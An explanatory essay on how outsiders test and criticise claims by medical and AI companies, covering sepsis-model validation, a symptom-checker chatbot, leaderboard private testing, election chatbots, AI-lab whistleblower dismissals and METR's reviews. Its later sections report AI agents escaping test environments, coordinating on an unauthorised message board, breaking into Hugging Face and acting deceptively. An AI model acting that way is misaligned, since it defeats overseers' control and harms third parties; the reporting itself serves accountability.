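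At the Karolinska Institute, the reporters added less evidence and mostly widened the audience. Hamsten was able to overrule Gerdin while few people outside the institute were watching, but not after the documentary appeared, although the papers and records were the same. Brookes's comparison of publicised and unpublicised image complaints also suggests that publicity matters. However, the story about Macchiarini's CV came out in the same month as the documentary, so it is impossible to say how much of the reversal the documentary caused.

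Publicity had also helped to create the trouble. Magazines had put Holmes on their covers, an American television network had made an admiring programme about Macchiarini, and much of the German press had taken Wirecard's side against the *Financial Times*. Those journalists had mostly relied on Holmes, Macchiarini or Wirecard for information. Carreyrou, McCrum and Lindquist found people with first-hand knowledge who had nothing to gain from those accounts being believed.

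## Independent tests of AI products

Carreyrou could test Theranos only with his own blood, which gave him a single comparison. AI products are much easier to test, because anyone can type questions into many of them. Their critics often need only the product itself, whereas Toner-Rodgers's critics had to argue about a laboratory that nobody could identify.

A hospital that buys a prediction tool can compare the tool's predictions with what happened to its own patients. Researchers call this external validation because the developer did not use these patients' data to build the tool. It measures how well the tool works at that hospital, but the developer can respond to a poor result by saying that the hospital set the tool up badly or has unusual patients.

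People without such records can test a public system with invented cases and save its answers. This proves that a failure can happen but doesn't show how often real users encounter it. The developer can reply that the tester looked for rare failures, or that a newer version has fixed them.

Critics can also audit a benchmark, a standard test developers use to compare their systems, by checking who ran it and which scores they published. An audit can show that a ranking favours some companies without showing which product is better.

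### Epic's sepsis alarm

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose medical records software runs in many US hospitals, offered those hospitals a model that repeatedly scored each patient's risk of sepsis. A hospital could set the model to alert staff whenever a score reached a threshold the hospital chose.

An alarm's sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom it flags. A false alarm is an alert for a patient without the condition. Lowering the score threshold for an alert raises sensitivity but also produces more false alarms, so developers often report a measure that covers all thresholds, the area under the curve (AUC). For a sepsis model, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would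 have an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model in its own documents.

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked this claim at their own hospital and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. They examined 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, used clinical records to decide which patients had developed sepsis, and counted only scores from before the sepsis began. They set the threshold score at 6, within the range Epic recommended.

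| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 843 of the 2,552 cases, a sensitivity of 33%, and its AUC was 0.63. About seven of every eight alerts were false alarms. Doctors had already treated many of the patients it caught, and only 183 of the 843 had not received antibiotics promptly.

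Epic replied that the study took a hypothetical approach and ignored the tuning that hospitals must do before using the model. It said each hospital has to choose a threshold that balances missed cases against extra work. That is true of any alarm, but it doesn't explain the low AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

Timing may explain more of the gap. When the Michigan team also counted scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, the AUC rose to 0.80, close to Epic's figure. A model can reach that AUC partly by flagging patients who are already visibly ill, when a warning is much less useful.

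Results at hospital systems other than Michigan's varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside validations of the first model, so it did worse than guessing in at least one study. This supports Epic's point that hospitals differ. But the first version used the same fixed formula everywhere, so a hospital could not tell from Epic's figures how well the model would work on its own wards.

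Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022, 17 months after the Michigan paper. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, this version learns from each hospital's data and uses an international consensus definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. That is a large improvement, but the model still produced many alerts, most of them false, and results differed widely between institutions. The study recommended that every hospital run its own validation.

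Because sepsis is uncommon, a model can have a good AUC and still raise many false alarms. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and that an alarm catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Staff will get 40 correct alerts and 95 false ones. This is why *Transforming sepsis management* recommends reporting the AUC together with the sensitivity and the share of alerts that are correct at the threshold hospitals use.

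### David Watkins and Babylon's symptom checker

Babylon Health, a London company, offered a chatbot that asked patients about their symptoms and advised them what to do. Thousands of people used it, including patients of GP at Hand, Babylon's online general practice in the National Health Service (NHS). In 2018 the company said its AI had scored 81% on questions like those in the qualifying exam for general practitioners, above the average for human candidates. The Royal College of General Practitioners, which sets the exam, dismissed the comparison because, as MedCity News reported, Babylon had used preparation materials that did not cover the exam's full range.

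Babylon also published a study that compared the chatbot with doctors on written cases. *Paper Review* (2018), on the website of the health informatics professor Enrico Coiera, objected that the cases covered conditions the system was already known to handle. A person had also translated each case into terms the software recognised, and may have added medical judgement. IE CGC's *Case Study 1 Babylon Health* notes that none of the study's authors was independent of Babylon. Before a pilot on its telephone advice line, the NHS checked the software against serious incidents in the area and found that it gave appropriate advice every time, but does not appear to have published the details.

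David Watkins, a cancer specialist at the Royal Marsden hospital in London, tested the chatbot himself by describing invented patients to it, and posted recordings on Twitter as @DrMurphy11. The BMJ reported that in one test he posed as a 67-year-old man who smoked 20 cigarettes a day and had central chest pain at rest. The chatbot suggested gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, and did not warn of a possible heart problem.

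Watkins revealed his identity at a Royal Society of Medicine event in February 2020. He said he had first alerted Babylon three years earlier, according to Digital Health's *Babylon Health tries to rubbish noted Twitter critic as ‘troll’* (2020). Within days the company called him a "troll" in a statement and accused him of more than 6,000 misleading attacks. It said he had run about 2,400 tests and raised concerns about fewer than 100, and that its clinicians had found genuine errors in 20. Babylon's clinical innovation director told the BBC that the chatbot gave safe information. Watkins told Pulse's *Babylon launches ‘troll’ attack on doctor who tested AI app* that he had simply entered common complaints and "red flag" symptoms, which can signal an emergency.

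The chatbot's error rate cannot be calculated from either 20 errors in 2,400 tests (0.8%) or 20 in 100 (20%). The 2,400 tests were not a sample of patients, because Watkins repeated some cases and included minor ailments such as colds, and the 100 were the results that had worried him. To judge safety, a tester would need to choose a set of dangerous cases in advance and measure the share the chatbot missed, and neither Watkins nor Babylon published such results. Still, the 20 admitted errors were enough to justify his request for independent testing, because missing one heart attack in a hundred would be a serious problem even if the chatbot handled every cold correctly.

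Britain's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, met Watkins in October 2020. *Regulator reveals ‘concerns’ over Babylon’s ‘chatbot’* reports that its clinical director for devices and its head of software wrote to him on 4 December. According to The Independent, they wrote, "Your concerns are all valid and ones that we share." The public learned of the letter only when journalists obtained it the next year.

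The agency had limited control over the chatbot. Babylon had registered it in the lowest risk class of medical devices, where manufacturers declare their own compliance with the rules. Earlier, when a columnist in The BMJ questioned Babylon's app for children, the agency said it would ask the company to stop describing it as "certified". Babylon told the columnist that it would not respond to her enquiry. The company ran out of money and collapsed in 2023.

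### Private versions on a chatbot ranking

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as an academic project and became the best-known ranking of AI models. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes the anonymity as a safeguard, because voters cannot favour a famous company.

The Arena turns the votes into a score that accounts for the strength of each model's opponents. If model A scores *d* points higher than model B, A's expected chance of winning a vote is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 30 points gives 54% and a lead of 100 gives 64%.

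Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one they chose. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in a single month before it released Llama 4, and also found extensive private testing by Google, OpenAI and Amazon.

Private testing can inflate a score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose that each of Meta's 27 versions has a true score of 1,300, and that the limited number of votes adds random error with a standard deviation of 15 points. The best of the 27 measured scores will be about two standard deviations above the average, or 1,330. A rival that submits one equally good model can expect 1,300.

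In practice, the versions' true scores also differ. If they vary with a standard deviation of 30 points, on top of the 15 points of luck, the best measured score will now be about 67 points above the average. About 54 of those points reflect voters' real preference for that version, and 13 are luck. New votes after release will gradually remove the 13 points but not the 54. The 54 points may still mislead buyers if the company has found the version that best suits Arena voters, who may like a chatty or flattering style, rather than the one that works best elsewhere.

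Singh and colleagues tried this on the Arena itself, submitting two identical copies of one model under different names, and the copies received scores 17 points apart. In their simulations, choosing the best of ten versions added about 100 points, though that figure depends on how much they assumed the versions would differ.

The study found other advantages for large companies. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third. When the team trained a model with more data from the Arena, its win rate on a test of similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The Arena had also stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired.

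LMArena, which runs the ranking, disputed the paper. It said that any developer could submit models for testing before release, and that submitting more models than a rival did not make the ranking unfair. It said it published a score only for the version that a company released, to stop companies from reporting their highest test score. It also called the simulations flawed and said that open models received about 40% of the votes, far more than the paper claimed.

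The last objection depends mostly on how open models are defined. The paper's estimate for fully open-source models was 8.9%, but including models with downloadable weights raises it to nearly 39%. The rule about released versions is a weaker defence, because a company that tests 27 versions can release the one with the best score.

Meta's entry also exposed a gap in that rule. In April 2025, Meta announced a high Arena score for an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick, which was tuned for conversation and was not the version people could download. The downloadable version later ranked far lower. LMArena said Meta had not interpreted its policy as LMArena expected, and tightened the rules. Meta said it experiments with many custom variants.

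Most of the paper's lead authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the ranking, and they began the study after noticing that one of their models was appearing less often than its rivals. They disclosed this and sent the Arena their recommendations before publication. Their interest doesn't affect the arithmetic of choosing the best of many scores, but it is a reason to check their count of private versions. That count relied partly on asking anonymous models who had made them, and models sometimes answer that question wrongly.

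### Seven chatbots on how to vote

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, Innovating for the Public Good, a research and advocacy group, commissioned a test of how AI products answered voters' questions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) covers 151,872 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The questions covered every candidate in 63 close races. The testers took the wording of the questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which reflect what people search for, though people may ask a chatbot differently.

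In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how, when and where to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate statement. The testers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. In Spanish, 32% of voting answers were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

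The gap between 13.9% and 5.9% matters because a chatbot can cite last year's rule without affecting anyone's vote. In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) described a study that found nearly a third of answers incomplete or outdated, but the study also counted omissions. The test by Gardner's group included hostile claims about Democratic candidates but none about Republicans, which suggests the group's political sympathies. That matters little for a registration deadline, which anyone can look up.

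Anthropic, which makes Claude, states in its own account of the election, *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (December 2026), that its safeguards pointed people to reliable sources. More than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting, up from about 0.5% in the October analysis in Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). These figures show how many people a wrong answer could reach but do not measure accuracy. Only Anthropic can see the conversations, so outsiders cannot check what its users were told.

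### Whether a test matches real use

Developers often object that testers did not use the same product as the public. Researchers usually send questions through a developer interface, which lets software query a model directly, because typing thousands of questions into a chat window is slow. The chat product adds hidden instructions, web search and sometimes a memory of earlier conversations. The full methodology of the seven-chatbot test was due only in the group's final report, and how the group collected each answer affects how well its error rates reflect voters' experience.

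The same dispute arose over an earlier election test. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that election officials and other experts rated answers from five AI models in early 2024 and found about half inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2 said that Californians could vote by text message, which is not legal anywhere in the United States. Meta told the Associated Press that the results were "meaningless" because the testers had used the developer interface instead of its consumer chatbot. The testers had acknowledged the difference in the Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn’t have all the answers* (2024), but pointed out that chatbots and other services run on the same underlying systems.

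Later research shows that the objection is sound but does not always favour the developer. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions to the developer interfaces and chat products of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within seconds of each other. The developer interfaces scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between successive versions of the model. Copying the chat products' published instructions and settings did not reliably close it.

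That evidence suggests that a test through the developer interface is more likely to overstate a chatbot's performance than to understate it. But Wang and colleagues switched off web search wherever they could, and their questions had fixed answers. Voting rules change, so a chat product that searches the web may answer questions about them better than the model alone. The companies also do not disclose exactly which model answers in the chat window, so the comparison could not be exact.

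Testers can avoid the problem by using real people's accounts. Just before the midterms, researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races. A browser extension asked ChatGPT the same political questions four times from each person's account, twice with the memory feature on and twice with it off. CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that with memory on, answers leaned slightly more towards the user's own party, by about 0.1 standard deviations. ChatGPT told people outright how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

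ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so without the four repeats the researchers could have mistaken ordinary variation for an effect of memory. They measured the answers' political slant but not whether the answers were correct, and they used two AI models to do the rating. Their method also needs volunteers who will let strangers' software into their accounts, which is why a test of this kind included 160 people while the voting test collected more than 150,000 answers.

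## Employees and invited reviewers at AI companies

Employees of an AI company, and the few outside evaluators it lets in, can see unreleased models, internal safety tests and staff arguments about them that people testing a released chatbot cannot. When they criticize the company, they usually say it is taking too great a risk with something the law allows. They seldom allege fraud, so there is usually no false statement to compare with a true record.

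The evidence is also confidential. An employee who shows it to an outsider may break a valid contract, which would give the company a lawful reason to dismiss them, whether or not that is its real reason. Erika Cheung could write to the agency that licensed Theranos's laboratory and had the power to inspect its machines. No US agency licenses AI models in this way.

### OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements

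Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a confidentiality agreement and a non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticise the company even if they revealed nothing secret. Much of their pay came as equity, a stake in the company that vests, or becomes theirs, over several years. The exit papers allowed OpenAI to cancel vested equity if they refused to sign.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign its lifelong agreement not to criticize the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. The agreement also forbade people to mention that it existed, so outsiders could not tell whether a former employee had no complaints or had promised not to voice them.

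OpenAI backed down within days after the news site Vox reported the terms. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents, with his signature, that allowed OpenAI to take equity back. The dispute ended quickly because the main evidence was a contract that anyone could read once it was public.

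In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter reproduced in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to promise not to punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. Companies would find that promise hard to make because the employee would decide when the other channels had failed. OpenAI replied that it already had ways for staff to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline.

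The confidentiality agreements stayed in place after the non-disparagement agreements ended. Earlier that year OpenAI had fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* relays Aschenbrenner's account that he had removed the sensitive parts of a document about safety precautions and shown it to three outside researchers for comment. OpenAI said the concerns he had raised internally did not lead to his dismissal. The question of what safety staff may show outsiders came up again in October 2026.

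### Two dismissals with disputed reasons

Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, sued the company in a California state court in June 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), Kim says he repeatedly told supervisors that xAI was neglecting safety as it developed its chatbot, Grok. He says the company fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present to its leaders on safety.

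This is Kim's account, not a court's finding. People later used Grok to make undressed images of real people, which caused a worldwide outcry. That supports his view that Grok had safety problems, but it doesn't show that he had warned of this one or that xAI fired him for his warnings. The most useful records would be the messages in which managers first discussed dismissing him, because they would show whether the idea came before his complaints and who knew about the presentation. His lawsuit may produce them, since each side in a US civil case can demand the other's documents.

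In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed the launch of "adult mode", a planned setting for sexual content in ChatGPT, and had raised concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for whistleblower protection, report that she lost her job within weeks of objecting. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with her objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex. She denies the discrimination allegation.

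Retaliation would look less likely if the discrimination complaint came before she opposed the launch. A later complaint would leave the question open, because a complaint can be true and still serve as a pretext. An investigator would need to know the complaint's date and how OpenAI had treated other managers accused of the same thing. All of these records belong to OpenAI, which is why Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation.

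### Resignations

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic in protest. He wrote that the two companies were racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and "gambling with our lives". He also said that some people working on AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade.

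Huamani (2026) reported in *Gambling with our lives* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Neither company immediately responded to her requests for comment. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

Some of the facts behind Coxon's warning were already public. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computers. Coxon added an insider's judgement of the companies' priorities. A list of each time safety staff asked for a delay, and what was decided, would show whether the companies put competition first, though no record could settle whether the overall risk is acceptable.

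By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. "Broken" is a judgement too, but drafts of the safety reports could help test it by showing whether anyone had removed warnings before publication.

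### The Midas Project and California's safety law

When a company has promised not to take a risk, critics don't have to argue about whether the risk is acceptable. In 2025 Bommasani and colleagues noted that a developer could break its own safety policy without breaking any law. That changed in California in January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. The law requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids misleading statements about compliance.

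A month later the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Altman had said it was the first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, explains that at that level the framework requires safeguards to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

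OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only if a model combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous.

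OpenAI also admitted that it has no definitive measure of long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests and its experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks independently. That is a reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion, although task-length benchmarks may not measure the kind of autonomy the framework covers.

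The Midas Project worked from published documents, so OpenAI could not limit what the project saw or said. A court could interpret the framework from the same documents, but it would need OpenAI's test results and the advice of the company's internal Safety Advisory Group to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. The state attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

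### The October dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study what the agents had done. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, was their technical contact, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the inquiry.

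About five weeks after the outsiders published their report, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on its safety team. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information. In a four-page letter published on 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to *The Information*, a news site, and said they feared the company would use their dismissal to end or restrict its work with METR.

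The three gave different accounts of why OpenAI fired them. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which implied that he had leaked company secrets. He denies leaking secrets, and the letter describes him removing sensitive details from material before he shared it (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said she had been given access for recruiting work and had later asked the IT department to remove it, which it did not do.

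CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes a public statement in which OpenAI said it had acted after "a thorough investigation". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said all three had violated its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo, a research leader agreed "strongly" with the letter's recommendations and said that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

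The two sides agree that the dismissals happened, that OpenAI cited its rules on information, and that Korbak worked with METR on the company's behalf. The former employees are the only source for what managers told them, and OpenAI is the only source for the alleged pattern of violations. An employer has good reasons not to publish personnel files, especially when the alleged offence involves secrets, but those reasons do not explain why OpenAI would refuse to give the details to the employees themselves, as Korbak says it did.

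Office records could largely establish whether Wang, Balesni and Korbak broke OpenAI's rules. An investigator could check Wang's request to the IT department against the log of when she opened the mailbox, and the files Balesni shared against the policy that covered them. Korbak's messages to METR would show what he disclosed. METR has copies but declined to comment to NPR. Even if the records show violations, OpenAI could have used them as a pretext, so the investigator would also have to ask whether it dismissed other employees for similar violations.

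The former employees also say that their dismissal has made colleagues afraid to speak. That claim depends less on OpenAI's motive, because employees who cannot tell which conduct led to the three dismissals may avoid any conduct that could have been the reason. The evidence for the fear is the letter itself and Wang's posts. In July, before the dismissals, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter calling for slower development.

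### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the Hugging Face inquiry. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, planned to spend two days at OpenAI. The company invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data, and they spent six days there in all. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

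The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These numbers depended on which records OpenAI supplied. It first provided about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. Transcripts selected this way cannot show how many agents used the board but stayed out of the attack. On the third visit, the investigators received 1,196 transcripts, chosen because the agents had interacted with the board.

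To check that this larger set was nearly complete, they picked 100 random messages from a copy of the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the messages. A sample that size can reveal a serious gap. If missing agents had written 5% of the messages, only about one such sample in 170 would contain none of theirs.

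The check was limited because OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, after its agents had gained administrator rights over part of the company's systems and could in principle have deleted messages. METR thinks this unlikely but could not rule it out.

The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read. The investigators had to delegate most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the attacking agents. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. The investigators could not question the research model behind the other 95%. OpenAI said it had also withdrawn that model from its own researchers.

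OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine and the seven questions they would answer. The scope left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's response. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from over a hundred in the private version, and removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

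METR also acknowledges that its need for good relations with AI companies affected its judgement calls during drafting and editing, as did its wish not to discourage them from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. It stands by its conclusions, but readers cannot tell which passages these considerations changed.

Some commenters on the LessWrong forum's post of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected to the word "independent". One praised the investigators' work but argued that OpenAI could edit the text and deny the investigators access next time. This commenter wanted an outside body to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more data.

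The narrow scope soon mattered, when researchers with no access to OpenAI discovered nearly 20,000 messages that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had posted on an abandoned German website over several weeks. Senator Richard Blumenthal raised the discovery in a September letter to Altman, asking whether OpenAI had refused METR and Redwood any information they requested and whether it had given them data about the German site (Blumenthal, 2026).

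OpenAI also published its own 37-page report on the same day as the outsiders' 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In it, OpenAI admitted that training may have accidentally rewarded some of the behaviour behind the attack. The outsiders did not examine the earlier incidents in training, so the admission rests on OpenAI's word, although a company has little reason to invent such a fault.

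Greg Casar, a member of the House of Representatives, asked OpenAI for the logs of the incidents. In a follow-up letter, he complained that OpenAI had not released them and had instead pointed to its own publications and the invited assessment by METR and Redwood. A company can decline such a request, but it has much less freedom to refuse a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August. It could cover records that the outside reviewers never saw.

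### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

With Anthropic's consent, METR has also reviewed the company's risk reports, which assess the dangers of its own models. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the February 2026 report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion.

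In October METR reviewed another section, on misalignment, meaning an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a light review that relied on a single internal document. In November METR published a much deeper study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

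| | OpenAI break-in, August | Anthropic misalignment section, October | Anthropic research speed, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | About 1,300 transcripts and nine researchers | One internal report | Private risk report, internal data and about 15 interviews |
| Time at the company | Six days | None | Eleven weeks |
| Company's power over the text | Remove non-public information | Remove any part or veto publication | Remove non-public information |
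| What it removed | Some quotations, figures and training details | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had the most power over the October review and removed nothing from it, probably because reviewers who read one report learn little that would help a rival. Reviewers learn much more when they spend eleven weeks with internal data, so the amount a company removes is a poor measure of how much it has to hide.

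The November dispute began with a sentence in Anthropic's public August risk report, which said AI had sped up the company's work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

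The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but did not show how close that estimate was to 2 or how unsure the company was. The number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

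METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main measure, an index of benchmark scores, showed progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. This range is too wide to show whether the true figure is above or below 2. METR's stronger criticism is that Anthropic described an uncertain figure close to 2 as if it were clearly lower.

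Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence behind the larger judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed this evidence to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, since such details would help Anthropic's competitors. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

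Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the report led many people to expect faster progress. A second team with the same access could test METR's interpretation without publishing any secrets, but Anthropic would have to agree to grant that access.

On 10 November, five days after METR's publications, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the policy's threshold, which covers both observed and expected speed-ups. It said it based this on the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic therefore did not concede METR's point that the July models might already have crossed the threshold.

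## Charges that failed or remain disputed

Most of the critics described so far were right, which is partly why people still write about them. Other charges failed, remain disputed, or came from critics who would profit if investors believed them. The immunologist Thereza Imanishi-Kari spent ten years in a dispute that grew into a charge of fraud before a federal panel cleared her. Engineers still disagree about a 2021 Google paper on chip design that one of the company's managers challenged. The doctors who accused an Alzheimer's researcher of manipulating data had bet against the shares of the company he advised.

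### A dispute about mouse antibodies

In April 1986 the journal *Cell* published a paper from two laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one headed by Imanishi-Kari and the other by the Nobel laureate David Baltimore. The researchers had inserted an antibody gene from one strain of mouse into another. They reported that the mice's own genes then made many antibodies resembling those of the inserted gene. Nobody had expected one added gene to change what the others produced.

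Margot O'Toole had joined Imanishi-Kari's laboratory for a year to extend this work. In May 1986 she read a notebook that a colleague had left behind and found 17 pages of data that seemed inconsistent with the paper. According to *Thereza Imanishi-Kari, Ph.D., DAB No. 1582 (1996)*, the decision by the US health department's Departmental Appeals Board that later ended the case, she did not think at that point that it was fraud and wanted to keep the matter among friends.

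Two Boston scientists who knew both women reviewed the data with Imanishi-Kari and were satisfied. O'Toole was not, and took her concerns to MIT. MIT's reviewer, Herman Eisen, thought she had raised real questions of interpretation that scientists normally settle with more experiments. A panel at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) then found errors serious enough to need published corrections but no evidence of misconduct.

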